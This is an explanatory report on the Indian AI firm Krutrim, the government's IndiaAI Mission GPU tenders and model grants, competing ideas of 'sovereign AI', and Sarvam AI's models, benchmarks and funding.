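# Krutrim, the IndiaAI Mission and India's push for sovereign AI

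## Krutrim and the government's AI programme

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company that Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola, started in 2023. In January 2024 it raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which made it India's first AI unicorn (a private start-up worth at least $1 billion), according to Business Today (2026). Aggarwal promoted it as India's own answer to foreign AI, with plans ranging from models to chips. It has since narrowed its business to renting computing power and AI tools to companies, according to Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026).

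In the same months, the Indian government was drawing up its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, with ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) to spend over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a unit called IndiaAI. One of the Mission's seven parts makes computing power cheaper for Indian users. Another supports Indian organisations that build foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A company that trained models and also rented out computing power could in principle have had a place in both parts.

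### What "sovereign" can mean

Krutrim and the government have both described their work as "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control. But an AI service rests on several layers, and a country can control one while depending on foreigners for the next. The government's press office, PIB, also describes AI as a stack of layers, with applications resting on models.

In India, data sovereignty usually means that data stays in the country and under Indian law. Bhashini, the government's language translation service, now runs on the cloud of Yotta, an Indian company. In an announcement published by Digital India, Yotta says this keeps Bhashini's datasets, models and exchanges with citizens within Indian jurisdiction.

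IndiaAI's table of the 45,081 AI chips that suppliers have offered to the Mission lists only designs by Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. About four-fifths are Nvidia's. In *From Proposals to Products*, a policy note for the Indian think tank IMPRI, Prisha Sachdeva points out that India has no factories able to make such advanced chips, which leaves the programme exposed to other countries' export controls.

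A data centre in India can still depend on a foreign operator. Ishan Infotech and Sify, two Indian firms in the same table, list Google Cloud as their cloud provider and together supply about a fifth of the chips. Whether this arrangement counts as sovereign depends on whether the test is where the machines are, who holds the contract or whose platform runs them.

Control over the model itself depends largely on who trained it and on what terms others may use it. A developer that trains a model from scratch, starting from random values, decides what goes into it. A developer can also take a foreign model with open weights, whose maker has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, and run it on machines in India. The foreign maker cannot take that copy back, but it chose the training data and will decide whether there is a next version. Access through a foreign company's online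 service gives the least control. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* reports that restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, revived Indian talk of sovereign AI in June 2026. People had dismissed the idea while powerful foreign models were easy to get.

Another aspect of sovereignty is who runs the system day to day and whose software they use. In a press release, the American software company Cloudera (2025) called Krutrim "India's own sovereign cloud platform" while announcing that Krutrim's cloud would use Cloudera's software to handle Ola's data. The label fits if sovereignty requires an Indian operator, but not if it requires Indian technology throughout.

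The government itself uses the term "sovereign AI" loosely. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes the work of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the Mission funds, as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". That can be true of the model and its operation but not of the chips, since Sachdeva notes that all the developers the Mission selected train on imported ones.

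### Subsidised computing power

The Mission's first target was 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. The government drew up a list of approved private suppliers, a process Indian officials call empanelment, rather than setting out to own the chips itself. Start-ups, universities, public bodies and other approved users rent GPUs from these suppliers by the hour, and the Mission pays part of the bill.

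IndiaAI published the first tender on 16 August 2024, and more than 50 service providers came to a preliminary meeting that month. IndiaAI had received 19 bids by the 28 November deadline. Officials invited 13 bidders to present their plans to a technical committee. Ten passed, and officials opened their price offers on 22 January 2025. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the result on 30 January, as MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) records.

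For each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the rate, and other bidders can join the list for that chip only if they match it. E2E Networks offered one common version of Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers use to train large models, at ₹170 an hour, against a published market price of ₹480. The Mission then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's cost, which would lower that price to as little as ₹102 an hour. A place on the list lasts 36 months, and the two sides can extend it by another 12.

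The ten firms offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a ministerial reply to parliament, reports that 14,461 of these were already installed and ready for use. So at first the scheme mostly bought cheaper access to machines that private companies had installed anyway.

Three more rounds followed. The government named seven bidders in the second round and put the new total at 34,333 GPUs in PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, released on 30 May 2025. The third round added about 3,850 GPUs. Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, said they all came from suppliers already on the list, according to Telecom Live's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. By around the start of the fourth round, the government had paid about ₹761 crore in subsidies, and users had taken up about 58%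 of the GPUs on offer. Nine companies then cleared that round's technical stage, though bidders complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain.

Krutrim appears in none of these lists, but they are not equally strong evidence that it did not bid. IndiaAI's list of 19 covers everyone who submitted a bid in the first round, so Krutrim did not bid then under its own name. The second-round list names only the seven firms whose prices the government published, and the fourth-round list names only the nine that had passed a technical test, so both would omit a company that bid but was eliminated earlier. The third round admitted no newcomers.

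Companies that missed out in the first round could still join in the second. Netmagic, which was not among the original 19, joined then, as did Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify, which had bid in the first round but not reached the final ten.

A company can also take part as another supplier's partner or subcontractor. IndiaAI's table of suppliers names the partners of some bidders: Google Cloud for Ishan and Sify, and NTT and Neysa Networks for Netmagic. Krutrim is not among these partners. A subcontractor further down the chain might not appear in the table, so the lists rule out only a role as a named supplier.

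### The call for Indian models

On 30 January 2025, the day of the first GPU announcement, Vaishnaw opened a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. Start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs could propose large language models (LLMs), which work mainly with text, "multimodal" models that also handle images or sound, or smaller language models for a single field such as health or farming. MeitY required builders to train on Indian datasets but did not restrict whose chips they used. Assessors were to judge the team, technical approach, timetable, likely uses, compliance with Indian data law, capacity to grow and budget.

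The Mission could support a project with grants and computing credits, released as the project reached its milestones, or invest in return for shares. Applicants could also raise money elsewhere. A person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business that selected model builders had all of their computing costs covered, while others got 40% (*Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). Sachdeva puts the budget for this part of the Mission at about ₹1,971 crore.

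IndiaAI had received 67 proposals by 15 February, 22 for large models and 45 for small specialised ones, according to CIO Insider's *The IndiaAI Mission to Develop Indigenous AI models* (2025). IndiaAI counted 506 when the third phase of the call closed on 30 April.

Krutrim was among the early applicants, according to an Indian Express story that February, which drew on a senior government official and also named Sarvam and another start-up, CoRover. Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model* repeated the claim, as did its *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* two months later, so all three articles rest on a single report. That report is fairly specific, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. There is no public information on what Krutrim proposed to build, at what size or for how much money.

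The government chose in three steps:

- On 26 April 2025 it selected Sarvam AI, to build an open-source model of 120 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)
- On 30 May it announced Soket AI, also for a 120-billion-parameter model; Gnani AI, for a 14-billion-parameter voice model; and Gan AI, for a 70-billion-parameter model with an emphasis on turning text into speech.
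- In September it added eight more: BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay; Tech Mahindra; Fractal Analytics; Avataar AI; Zeinteiq Aitech Innovations; Genloop Intelligence; NeuroDX, also known as Intellihealth; and Shodh AI.

BharatGen received the largest sum, ₹988.6 crore, to work towards a trillion-parameter model. Entrepreneur lists all 12 winners, and Krutrim is not among them. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, which reported the September selections, lists only 11 because it omits Soket, an earlier winner included in the official May release.

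Some later accounts give a figure of 20 instead of 12 because they count proposals rather than the organisations that the government has named as selected. According to the Deccan Chronicle, Vaishnaw told the lower house of parliament in July 2026 that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. Sachdeva uses both figures in the same note without treating them as contradictory.

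The 12 large models, however, do not correspond one to one with the 12 organisations. The September group alone included builders of both large and small models, as the headline of Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* shows. Some organisations may have more than one proposal, or the government may have approved others without naming them. Only 12 names have been published, so the larger figure is not evidence that Krutrim was selected later, but it does not strictly rule that out.

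### No stated reason

Neither the ministry nor the company has publicly explained why Krutrim was left out. It is unclear whether the ministry rejected the proposal, since Krutrim could have withdrawn it or the assessors could have left it undecided.

In June 2025 officials told the newspaper Business Standard that the government was unlikely to consider applications from large IT services companies or well-funded AI firms, because these could buy their own GPUs. "Taxpayers' money cannot be given to these companies," one official said in the story, which Rediff carried as *Big Tech May Miss Out on IndiaAI Mission Support* (2025). Krutrim, a start-up with a billion-dollar valuation, seems to fit the description. But the officials were anonymous and named no company, and three months later the government selected Tech Mahindra, a large IT services company. If this was ever the rule, the ministry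 did not keep to it, so it cannot be taken as the reason in Krutrim's case.

Krutrim has said little about its dealings with the programme. In February 2026 the government held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen presented new models. Krutrim had advertised a booth there, but Business Today reported that the company was largely absent from the main stage, had no executives on the panels and had no major product to announce. Krutrim declined to comment.

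### Government work outside the Mission

Krutrim did work on at least one prominent public project, a chatbot called Kumbh Sah'AI'yak for visitors to the Maha Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage to Prayagraj in northern India. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched it on 13 December 2024. It gave directions and festival information in several languages. The festival authority and a technology agency of the state of Uttar Pradesh were responsible for the chatbot, and it ran on an open-source language model that Krutrim provided, according to The Week's *Multi-lingual AI chatbot to assist visitors during Maha Kumbh Mela 2025* (2024).

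According to *Kumbh Sah'AI'yak* (2025), by Samagra, the consultancy that brought the partners together, Krutrim hosted open-source models and Bhashini, a state service, improved the handling of Indian languages. PIB identifies the technology as Llama, the family of models that the American company Meta develops and publishes. Krutrim was therefore the cloud host for a foreign model serving Indian pilgrims, which made the service sovereign at some layers but not at the model layer.

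In June 2025, within weeks of the May selections, Krutrim bought BharatSah'AI'yak, Samagra's platform for building public-sector chatbots, and took on Samagra's AI team. The platform had been used to build Ama Krushi, a voice assistant that advises farmers in the eastern state of Odisha on crops and government schemes, according to Inc42's *Krutrim Buys BharatSah’AI’yak To Expand AI Footprint Across Public Sector*. The purchase gave Krutrim a line of public-sector business that did not depend on winning a place in the Mission.

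## Krutrim's case for AI built in India

Aggarwal's argument for Krutrim started from data. In July 2024 he told the news agency ANI that India was suffering from "techno-colonialism". He said India produces 20% of the world's digital data but stores only a tenth of it at home. The rest, he said, goes to data centres abroad, where large technology companies use it to build AI that they sell back to Indians in dollars. In the interview, which appears in ThePrint's *Ola founder coins term ‘techno-colonialism’*, he compared this with how the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India, took cotton out of the country and brought back clothes.

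The argument can hold even if the percentages are somewhat wrong. In a trade like this, most of the profit and nearly all of the skill stay with whoever does the processing. A country that sells the raw material and buys the finished product may never learn to make it. If banks, schools and government offices all come to rely on foreign AI, the seller can set prices and terms across much of the economy.

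ANI gave its own example, in which someone abroad had reworked one of its recent stories and served it to ANI's Indian subscribers without proper credit. Aggarwal thought foreign companies could strike deals with Indian publishers, as they do elsewhere, but that this would not be enough. "These are technology battles," he said, and India had to build its own technology.

### Is data like cotton?

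Aggarwal seems to have inferred his 20% figure from population. He told ANI that Indians are a fifth of humanity and, because they are young, should produce more data per head than others. But how much data a person produces also depends on income, devices and internet access. He gave no source for his claim that nine-tenths of India's data leaves the country. Even if that is right, a company that stores an Indian customer's files abroad does not necessarily train AI on them.

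*Krutrim LLM*, a paper by Krutrim's own researchers (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), gives a more useful figure for language models. It puts Indian languages at just 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use, although India has 18% of the world's people. Indians also write a great deal in English, so the country's real share of the text is higher. Still, the figure suggests a different complaint from Aggarwal's, that foreign models serve Indians badly because they were trained on so little Indian text. That is a good reason to build models in India, but keeping more data in the country would make the problem worse, because foreign developers would have even less Indian text to train on.

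The comparison with cotton also fails because data can be copied. An Indian company can train on the same web pages as an American one, but India could not use cotton that had been shipped to England. The analogy works better for data that only a platform holds, such as searches or conversations with a chatbot. It also works for the money Indians pay for foreign chatbots, which does leave the country. But they can stop paying, whereas the East India Company had an army and collected taxes by force.

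Aggarwal wanted people to own what they create and to share much more of it openly, with privacy protections, so that India could train "the largest intelligence possible". He did not want to lock Indian data away, and foreign developers could also use whatever was shared openly. His plan therefore needed Indian companies that could make better use of the data than foreign developers did.

### One company for every layer

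Aggarwal modelled this on India's public digital systems, such as UPI, which lets rival banks and apps send one another payments. But Krutrim was a private company that meant to own the whole system. According to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, Aggarwal wanted to take on OpenAI in AI models, Nvidia in chips and Microsoft in data centres. Owning all three layers would make Krutrim less dependent on suppliers, but it is extremely expensive. Aggarwal told ANI that Indian business would have to invest for "a decade or two", with government incentives, because the country was so far behind.

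Ola had already left Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in May 2024. The dispute began when LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, removed a post by Aggarwal about what he called "pronoun illness". On 9 May he accused LinkedIn's AI of imposing a political view on Indian users. Two days later he announced that Ola would move all its computing off Azure within a week. Outlook Business' *Ola Completes Transition from Azure to Krutim AI* reports that he then said the move was complete and Ola's Azure spending was zero. He offered a year of free cloud service to any developer who also left Azure and did not go back, and said more than 2,500 had signed up.

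If Aggarwal's account is right, Krutrim could run a large business's systems at short notice, which is an achievement. Krutrim's website still presents Ola's move as its showcase, citing thousands of virtual machines and petabytes of data. But Aggarwal controlled both the customer and the supplier, so the move is not evidence that an outside company would make the same choice. It also did not address the original grievance, because LinkedIn's moderation did not depend on where Ola rented its servers.

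### A model and tokenizer for Indian languages

Krutrim made its technical case in two papers. Kallappa and colleagues describe a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They used Nvidia H100 chips and about 10²³ arithmetic operations. That total is consistent with the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 8.4 × 10²².

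They say the training data included hundreds of billions of tokens in Indian languages. Finding that much was hard. In the other paper, *Krutrim LLM*, Kumar, Kakde and colleagues (2024) went through 93 snapshots of Common Crawl, about 7 petabytes, kept English and 11 Indian languages, and removed duplicates and garbled text. Hindi made up about three-fifths of the remaining Indian-language text, and Assamese almost none. To find more, the team extracted text from scanned newspapers and books, using software that first located the articles on a page or identified a book's script. A foreign developer has less reason to take this trouble, which is probably the best argument in either paper for a local developer. Krutrim did some of the work on servers rented from Amazon.

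The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer keeps a fixed list of pieces. If a language was rare in the text used to draw up the list, few of its words will be on it, and the tokenizer has to chop them into small fragments. Kumar and colleagues compared their tokenizer with the one OpenAI uses for GPT-4o by counting the average number of tokens per word:

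| Language | Krutrim | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.39 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| Punjabi | 1.56 | 2.68 |
| Odia | 1.80 | 6.39 |
| English | 1.48 | 1.33 |

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, and AI companies usually charge by the token. At a hypothetical price of ₹100 per million tokens, a million words of Odia would cost ₹639 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and ₹180 with Krutrim's. Using fewer tokens per word also lets a model take in more text at once. Krutrim's model could take in 4,096 tokens at a time, which is about 2,280 words of Odia with its own tokenizer and 640 with GPT-4o's.

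For Hindi, which has far more speakers than Odia, the saving is only 14%, and English costs 11% more. These figures assume that both models charge the same per token. In practice, the price depends much more on the model's size and how efficiently the company runs it, so a cheap foreign model could easily cancel the saving in Hindi, though less easily in Odia.

After the main training, Kallappa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Indian topics and tasks. To match the values of Indian users, they then used direct preference optimization, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjust it to make the better one more likely. The first batch of about 20,000 examples covered only safety, and later batches covered other subjects. Examples like these can teach a model what to avoid, but they provide little support for claims about the values of more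 than a billion people.

### How good was it?

Kallappa and colleagues compared the model's performance in English with that of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023. Krutrim's model did better on 10 of 16 tests and averaged 0.57 against Llama 2's 0.55. It did worse at simple arithmetic, scoring 0.06 against 0.16.

The main comparison in Indian languages was with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the reported gaps are much larger. Krutrim's model correctly judged whether a text was positive or negative at least 94% of the time in all eight languages. GPT-3.5 did just as well in Hindi, at 96%, but was right only about half the time in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

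Some of the other numbers look unreliable. GPT-3.5 has the same seven scores for translation as for recognising paraphrases, although the two tasks are scored differently, so at least one set is probably a copying error. In the paper's text, Krutrim's lead over GPT-3.5 in the Tamil and Telugu sentiment tests is more than 0.8 points, but in the table it is about half that.

The choice of rivals also makes the model look better. Kallappa and colleagues left out Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, two newer open-weight models, because their makers had used far more computing power and because, the researchers said, the models did poorly in Indian languages. Comparing models with similar training budgets is a reasonable way to judge whether Krutrim's engineers were competent, and the results suggest they were. But the comparison is less useful to customers, who don't care how much a model cost to train when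 choosing one.

Before further training, the chatbot's model gave false answers to about a third of factual questions. The team then connected it to web search and taught it to answer only from the sources it found. On Krutrim's own test, its accuracy rose from 69% at launch to 79%. Two search chatbots that the paper does not name scored 77% and 81%.

### From the model to Kruti

In June 2025 Krutrim launched its flagship product, a free assistant called Kruti that could answer questions and book Ola cabs. It worked in 13 Indian languages. Kruti ran on Krutrim's own newer model, Krutrim V2, together with open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*. The 2025 paper covers only the 7-billion-parameter model, so it does not show whether V2 was also trained from scratch or built on someone else's open weights.

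Few people used Kruti. By September it had about 207,000 downloads, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India that month. Developers downloaded Krutrim's open models only about a thousand times a month, while popular models get millions of downloads. Entrepreneur India reported that Kruti had gone offline on every platform by May 2026.

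Former staff partly blame constant changes of plan. In early 2025 Aggarwal wanted to build something like Perplexity, an American search chatbot. A former executive told Outlook Business that this mostly required engineers who could plug in existing open-source models, but Krutrim had hired people to train its own. Another left because Aggarwal wanted to build in six months what had taken Amazon's cloud business about 25 years. Both spoke anonymously and Ola declined to comment, but the magazine names eight senior people who left, including the head of engineering.

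### Running short of money

Krutrim was also trying to do this with very little outside money. By the end of 2025, it had reported raising none since its first $50 million. Outlook Business reported that Krutrim had hoped to raise $500 million and cut the target to $300 million when investors showed little interest. The company denied holding talks over the smaller sum. Aggarwal used part of his stake in Ola Electric, the group's scooter maker, as security for loans to Krutrim. In early 2025, he announced an investment of ₹2,000 crore, reportedly from his family office, and promised to bring the total to ₹10,000 crore. By the end of the year, the total had not reached that amount, and the IndiaAI Mission had not chosen Krutrim for support.

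The chips were probably the most ambitious part of the plan. Anantam IAS's *Krutrim*, a coaching guide for civil service exams and so a weak source, lists three designs: Bodhi-1 for running AI models, Sarv-1 for servers and Ojas for devices. It gives a target of 2026–27 for the first samples. Sarv-1 was to use technology from Arm, a British chip designer, and a foreign factory was to make the chips, so Krutrim would have depended on foreign suppliers even if the plan had succeeded. Much of the chip team quit, the schedule slipped, and Krutrim paused the work in late 2025.

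Job cuts had begun in June 2025. In July the company dismissed more than 100 people, most of them linguists working in languages such as Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Marathi. Vishwakarma's *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim lays off 100 employees* reports that Krutrim had hired them only about six months earlier to train and test Kruti. In September it cut about 50 more, including specialists in Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. That brought the year's total to around 200, and the linguistics team had shrunk from about 600 people to 400. Most of these details come originally from reports in one newspaper, The Economic Times.

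Krutrim said this was because the linguists had finished the current phase of labelling data. That is plausible, because labelling often comes in bursts, and Mujeeb, a journalist at Startup Pedia, reported in September that the company was still working on its next model, Krutrim 3. But these had been full-time jobs, and knowledge of Indian languages was the main advantage Krutrim claimed over its foreign rivals.

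### The turn to cloud services

In May 2026 Krutrim announced that it was now a cloud company. It described the change, which included pausing its work on chips, as a deliberate shift of money and staff to the part of the business that could support itself. It reported FY26 revenue of about ₹300 crore, three times the previous year's, and its first annual profit, with a margin of more than 10%, which implies a profit of at least ₹30 crore. It said it had no immediate need for outside funding, even from Aggarwal, according to Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*.

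The announcement did not mention stopping work on models. Angel One's *Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim Realigns Strategy Towards AI Cloud Services in FY26* (2026) reports that Krutrim had put its language models on hold along with the chips.

It is unclear how much of the ₹300 crore came from outside Ola. Krutrim says it has more than 25 large business customers and has committed most of its GPU capacity to outside users. Its website names the telecoms company Airtel and the health company Practo among its customers. But a customer list does not show how much each customer pays, and GPU rental is only part of a cloud business. Around the end of 2025, when FY26 was about three-quarters over, Outlook Business found that the cloud service had no significant outside customers and that a large part of Krutrim's revenue came from Ola companies. Unless outside sales grew very fast in the final months,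 Ola companies probably supplied much of the year's revenue.

Ola Electric's *Submission of Audited Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) confirms that the scooter maker buys services from Krutrim and states that it deals with related companies on normal commercial terms. This is some reassurance that Ola Electric was not overpaying to make Krutrim look profitable. But Ola Electric is losing money, and its auditors treated its ability to stay in business as a key question, so it is a risky customer to depend on.

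The new business keeps part of Aggarwal's original case. Customers' data stays in India, at sites in Bengaluru and Hyderabad, and they pay in rupees. But the business largely gives up the part he thought mattered most, turning Indian data into Indian AI. That is now up to the customers, who may well use Krutrim's machines to run foreign models. Krutrim also says it built the cloud entirely in-house, "without external dependencies". That claim is hard to reconcile with its plan to use Cloudera's software, or with the Nvidia A100 chips that one customer praises on Krutrim's website.

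Krutrim has continued to cut jobs since its first profit. In late July 2026 it reportedly dismissed 20 to 25 people in product and engineering, after earlier cuts that year in sales and business operations. According to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026), the company did not confirm the number and said it reviews its structure from time to time as its priorities change.

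## Sarvam AI and the case for publicly funded models

Sarvam AI, the first company the Mission chose to build a model, started in 2023, the same year as Krutrim. Its founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, had both worked at AI4Bharat, a project at the engineering institute IIT Madras that develops AI for Indian languages. Sarvam later trained much larger models than Krutrim had, using GPUs that the government helped pay for.

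### A "digital colony"

On 17 November 2026 Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India could become a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this to when India exported cotton and imported cloth (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Aggarwal made almost the same comparison in 2024.

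Aggarwal was mostly worried about where India's data was stored, while Raghavan was worried that when Indians ask a chatbot questions, the questions go abroad and the developer trains on them, which improves the model and attracts more Indian users. Raghavan's argument is stronger because only the platform has those conversations. It applies less to businesses, since the big AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default.

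Unlike Aggarwal, who aims to own every layer, Sarvam's founders concentrate on models and accept that the chips will be Nvidia's. Kumar said in July 2026 that India needs "our own ability to build models", according to *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026).

Running foreign open-weight models on Indian servers would be enough to stop conversations from being sent abroad. Training models in India matters because of Raghavan's other complaint, that the country depends on whoever builds the next model.

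The government makes a similar case. PIB argues that models trained on Indian languages and local data will serve the public better and protect the country's "strategic autonomy". In June 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said India had asked the United States for assurances against abrupt cutoffs of AI technology. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that he wanted these assurances so that India could build models like Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure. So the government wants to use foreign models and have domestic ones to fall back on, which only helps if the domestic models are good enough to do the work.

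Public money comes into this because training is expensive and Indian AI companies, Krutrim included, have struggled to raise capital.

### What Sarvam received

Sarvam got six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Yotta, which also hosts Bhashini, supplied the chips. PIB puts the "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore.

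If all 4,096 chips were available day and night for six months (4,380 hours), they would provide about 17.9 million GPU-hours. If the ₹246.72 crore covered only this, each hour cost about ₹138. The Mission's average subsidised rate is ₹65, less than half that, according to figures Vaishnaw gave parliament, reported in siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*.

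The gap is partly because the average includes cheaper chips than the H100. ₹138 also seems to be the price before any subsidy. Outlook Business puts the project's cost at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. Taking 40% off ₹138 leaves about ₹83 an hour, which fits the ministry's promise of less than ₹100, repeated in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*.

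Sources disagree on whether the support covered all of Sarvam's bill or only 40%, so it is unclear who paid the other 60%. PIB's figure for the support equals the whole bill, which matches a source's account to Outlook Business of full subsidies for model builders. But Kumar said in November 2026 that Sarvam, like about 20 other start-ups, got a 40% discount and that the money went to the cloud providers.

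Both accounts could be right if the government treated the other 60% as an investment. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government was expected to receive 1–2% of Sarvam in return for computing support. That 60% comes to ₹148 crore, or roughly $16 million, about 1% of Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation. This is only a guess from the numbers, but if it is right, the public would have received shares for more than half of what it spent.

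Sarvam probably saved more from the Mission's bargaining over GPU prices than from the subsidy. At the published market price of ₹480 an hour, the same GPU time would have cost about ₹861 crore, though a customer this large would never have paid list price.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) objects to spending so much on chips. He points out that computing gets cheaper every year without government help, so a subsidy mostly speeds things up by a few years. He would rather spend the money on Indian-language data. But a few years can decide whether a start-up survives, and Sarvam's largest private investment came only after it had trained its models.

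### From a French base to training from scratch

Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-M, was a 23.6-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Under the Mission, Sarvam was supposed to train a model from scratch.

Sources differ on the new model's planned size. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 70 billion parameters, but the government's description of the project gives 120 billion. The government set the terms, so its figure is more reliable. Sarvam came fairly close to it with a 105-billion-parameter model, announced alongside a 30-billion-parameter one at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

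Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company made the two models. Both use a "mixture of experts" design. Their layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them. The larger model therefore uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, and the smaller one 2.4 billion, so both take much less compute to run than their size suggests.

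Sarvam trained its 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and its 105B model on 12 trillion, compared with 2 trillion for Krutrim's model. The data included web pages, code, mathematics and a good deal of text Sarvam generated with AI. Sarvam devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages.

Sarvam then fine-tuned the models on selected questions and answers. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for the attempts that pass a check. The team removed problems that the models always or never solved, because a model learns very little from them.

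Sarvam published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people change them and sell what they build with them. Sarvam says it did all the training in India on the Mission's GPUs.

By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the main training of the two models took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times as many as Krutrim's model. If each H100 managed 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a large training run, this would take about 900,000 GPU-hours, only a twentieth of the time Sarvam was given. The rest was not necessarily wasted, because reinforcement learning, generating data, trial runs and failed attempts also need GPUs and can easily use more than the main run. This suggests that most of the award went towards learning how to build such a model.

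### How good are they?

Sarvam's own results put the 105B model level with good open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, was less impressed in April 2026. The first five rows here are percentages that Sarvam published, and the last is the testing company's overall index:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
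| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 18 | 23 | 33 |

GLM-4.5-Air is Chinese and gpt-oss-120B is from OpenAI. The 30B model did worse against its rivals, scoring 12 on the index while China's GLM-4.7-Flash scored 30. Both models were still well ahead of Sarvam-M, which scored 8.

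The index uses different and often harder tests. The 105B model completed 1.5% of one set of difficult tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to guess when it didn't know a fact. It did better at using tools, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air in both the independent tests and Sarvam's own. Sarvam's release has at least one error, in which the text gives the 30B model's score on a mathematics competition as 88.3%. The table lists 80.0% for that model and 88.3% for the larger one.

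The index tests models in English, so it doesn't show how well they handle Indian languages. To test that, Sarvam wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into 22 Indian languages, in both native and Latin script. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers and rated the 105B model's better about 90% of the time. But Sarvam designed the test, and translated questions may not resemble what people ask. Native speakers would also be better judges than an AI model, which may be weakest in the rarest languages.

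Sarvam released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. In the company's tests, it averaged 73.9 on eight measures of conversation and tool use, compared with 74.0 for Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). It costs ₹25 per million output tokens. A social media post that Kanchwala cites converts this to $0.15 and calls the model more than five times cheaper than Google's, which costs $0.85. But ₹25 is about $0.27, so the model is about three times cheaper if both prices are for output tokens. A compressed version runs on a single Nvidia card, which is useful for banks or government offices that want to keep everything on their own premises.

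### Private money and a trillion parameters

In June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, the first part of a planned $300 million. HCLTech, a large Indian IT services company, put in $150 million. *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round* (Dina, 2026) explains that HCLTech already sells to banks, insurers and governments, some of which are nervous about sending sensitive data through American clouds. HCLTech therefore brought Sarvam access to customers as well as money.

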